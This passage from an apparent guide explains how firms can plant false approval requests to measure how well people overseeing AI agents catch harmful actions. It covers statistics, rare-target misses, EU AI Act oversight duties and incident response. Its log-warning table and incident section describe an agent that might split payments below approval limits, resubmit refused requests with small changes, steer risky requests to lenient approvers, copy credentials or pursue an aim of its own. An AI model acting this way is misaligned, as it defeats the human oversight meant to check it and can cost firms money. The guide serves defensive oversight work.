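Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 40 of 50 planted requests are caught, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

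| Planted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |

Even a team that catches all 60 planted requests could be missing about one harmful request in 20. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%. When a team misses none of *n* planted requests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a firm would need about 300 planted requests without a miss.

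Comparing two card designs takes even more planted requests. If one design has a true catch rate of 60% and the other 75%, a firm would need about 150 planted requests per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

All these figures depend on each decision being independent, which is rarely true when one person makes several. The 40 catches could come from four approvers who caught all ten of theirs and a fifth who caught none. The firm would then have something closer to five independent observations than 50. Hossain and colleagues warn that treating their 960 decisions as independent would overstate the study's precision, because each person made several decisions and the same scenarios recurred.

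A common correction divides the number of decisions by

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

where *k* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's decisions. With five approvers, ten planted requests each and a correlation of 0.2, the 50 decisions are worth about 18 independent ones. The interval then widens to between 57% and 92%. It is therefore better to plant a few requests with many approvers than many with a few, and to avoid reusing the same example.

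Small firms also have too few approval requests to gather test results quickly. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes an airport that inserted weapons into 2.9% of bag images. At that rate, an owner who sees ten approval requests a day would need more than 170 working days to see 50 planted ones. The firm could plant requests more often, but that would change how approvers behave.

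### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to overlook something if it rarely appears. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that appeared either in half of them or in only 1%. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 30% of the rare targets, compared with 7% of the common ones.

Evans and colleagues found the same pattern among professionals. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases in the hospital's screening programme showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were found by all six in the laboratory.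 The settings differed in other ways, but one would expect radiologists to take more care with patients who appeared to be real.

How often people miss a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on the overall rate of targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

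Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many misses are hasty answers that people would take back if they could. If so, giving approvers a short time to cancel an approval would help. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their answers doesn't remove the effect in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention.

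Judging a payment differs from spotting a shape, so these miss rates may not apply to approvals. The direction of the effect is still a good reason to distrust training exercises in which half of the requests are harmful. Based on the laboratory session, the hospital would have expected 12% of cancers to be missed, when the real figure was 30%.

### Whether planting keeps approvers alert

If people miss harmful requests because they are rare, planting some might help by making them seem more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in four experiments in which students searched for letters. Planted targets helped students find more of the real ones in every experiment, without increasing false alarms. In the last experiment, with 81 participants, detection of real targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%.

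When participants had to look for two different letters and only one appeared in the planted trials, they got no better at finding the other. A firm that plants only false payments may therefore not help its approvers notice a data leak. Telling participants about each planted target wasn't essential, but it seemed to help most with the kinds that the researchers seldom planted.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, but it also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe found that planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, and that people became no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. But they compared planting with having two people check every image, so their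 result doesn't show that planting is useless for someone who works alone. Each experiment was small, with 14 people doing the initial searches.

Becker and colleagues planted between a sixth and a quarter of their trials, far more than most workplaces would accept. At the 1–4% rate used in airports, any gain in alertness is probably smaller. Simulated phishing, the nearest equivalent in offices, has produced only slight improvements. Planting is therefore useful mainly for measuring the catch rate, and a firm shouldn't assume that rate will hold once the tests stop.

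### Trust and deception at work

Employees may reasonably resent an employer who tries to trick them. The firm can avoid most of the deception by telling them in advance that it will run tests, why, and who will see the results, and keeping only the timing secret. The airport screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, and the radiologists had agreed to take part. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case during normal work, so telling people about the tests doesn't have to spoil them.

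Personal scores are harder to justify. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their results. Buser and colleagues examined 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners to test whether such scores are reliable, meaning that differences between them reflect ability and not luck. About 100 inserted images per person gave a reliability of 0.7 on a scale from zero to one, if the images weren't too easy. The scores also predicted how well screeners did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them.

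Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. They found that reliability grows with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

*r*₂ = *kr*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the present reliability and *r*₂ is the reliability of a test *k* times as long. If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes almost 390. The numbers might differ for approval requests, but few approvers will ever see that many planted ones. A firm should therefore use the results to improve the card, the rules or the workload, not to discipline anyone.

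Tests that are too easy make individual scores even less meaningful. Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' results on odd and even days. The correlation was only 0.33 after seven months with an easy set of images, but reached 0.70 after one month with a harder set used for checked baggage.

Approvers might also dismiss an actual spoofed request as another test. Revealing each planted request as soon as the approver responds reduces this risk. An approver who refuses a suspicious payment and isn't told it was a test then knows that it wasn't one and should report it.

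### Warning signs in ordinary logs

Planted requests are occasional, but a firm can search its logs for signs of trouble every day. The simplest sign is an approval that came too quickly. Adults read about four words a second, so a 60-word card takes about 15 seconds to read, and someone who approves it in two seconds has read the title at most. That may be enough for a familiar payment, so the firm should time a few careful people on its own cards before deciding what counts as too fast.

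| Sign | Possible innocent reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals faster than reading allows | The request is familiar | Whether the approver can say what they allowed |
| An approver stops refusing anything | The agent or the rules have improved | Their answers to planted requests |
| A refused request returns slightly changed | The user asked for a correction | What changed, and who asked for it |
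| Several payments just below the approval limit | The supplier's normal price | The total paid to that account |
| Risky requests keep reaching the same lenient approver | That person is on duty | Who or what chose the approver |
| An action without an earlier approval | A standing grant covered it | The grant's limits and date |

None of these signs proves that an agent is misbehaving. They are useful for choosing which few of several thousand approvals should be reread by someone other than the original approver.

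### What to do after finding a false request

Suppose the bakery's bookkeeper discovers a payment approved last week went to an account that doesn't belong to the oven supplier. The owner should first stop the agent, revoke its standing grants and cancel any unused approvals. The owner should also replace the agent's passwords and keys, because it may have copied them, and call the bank immediately, because the chance of recovering a payment shrinks quickly.

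The next task is to preserve the evidence before anyone restarts or deletes the agent's session. This includes the tool calls, the cards as the approver saw them, the signed answers, and the emails and files the agent read. Copies should go somewhere the agent can't write to. Without the original documents, it may be impossible to tell whether an outsider planted an instruction, the agent pursued an aim of its own, or somebody made an honest mistake.

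Someone then has to review earlier approvals, even if the false request was refused. At a catch rate of *c*, approvers miss on average (1 − *c*)/*c* harmful requests for every one they catch. That is about 0.7 when *c* is 60%, and more than six when it is 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers. The review can start with payments to the same account, actions under the same grant and requests that drew on the same documents. It should also cover other agents that read those documents.

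Before turning the agent back on, the firm should fix the weakness and plant a harmless version of the request to test the fix. It should also tell the other approvers and the agent's supplier about the incident, since the same false request may have reached someone else.

European law will require some of these steps for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, an organisation using such a system must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the law defines it. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is a sensible minimum for approval records too, because a false request may go unnoticed for months.

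### What the EU's AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* text, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

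The article also says that overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the law. Awareness alone seems to offer limited protection, since few people in HAT-Lab noticed anything wrong after reading a notice about the risks. Responsibility is hard to divide because the maker designs the approval card, but the firm using it decides how many cards each person must answer.

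Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention planted requests. But a firm that has to show its oversight is effective will have a stronger case with results from planted requests than with a log of approvals.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them days before, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that pays a bakery's invoices would probably fall outside both groups, but one that screens the bakery's job applicants would probably be high-risk.
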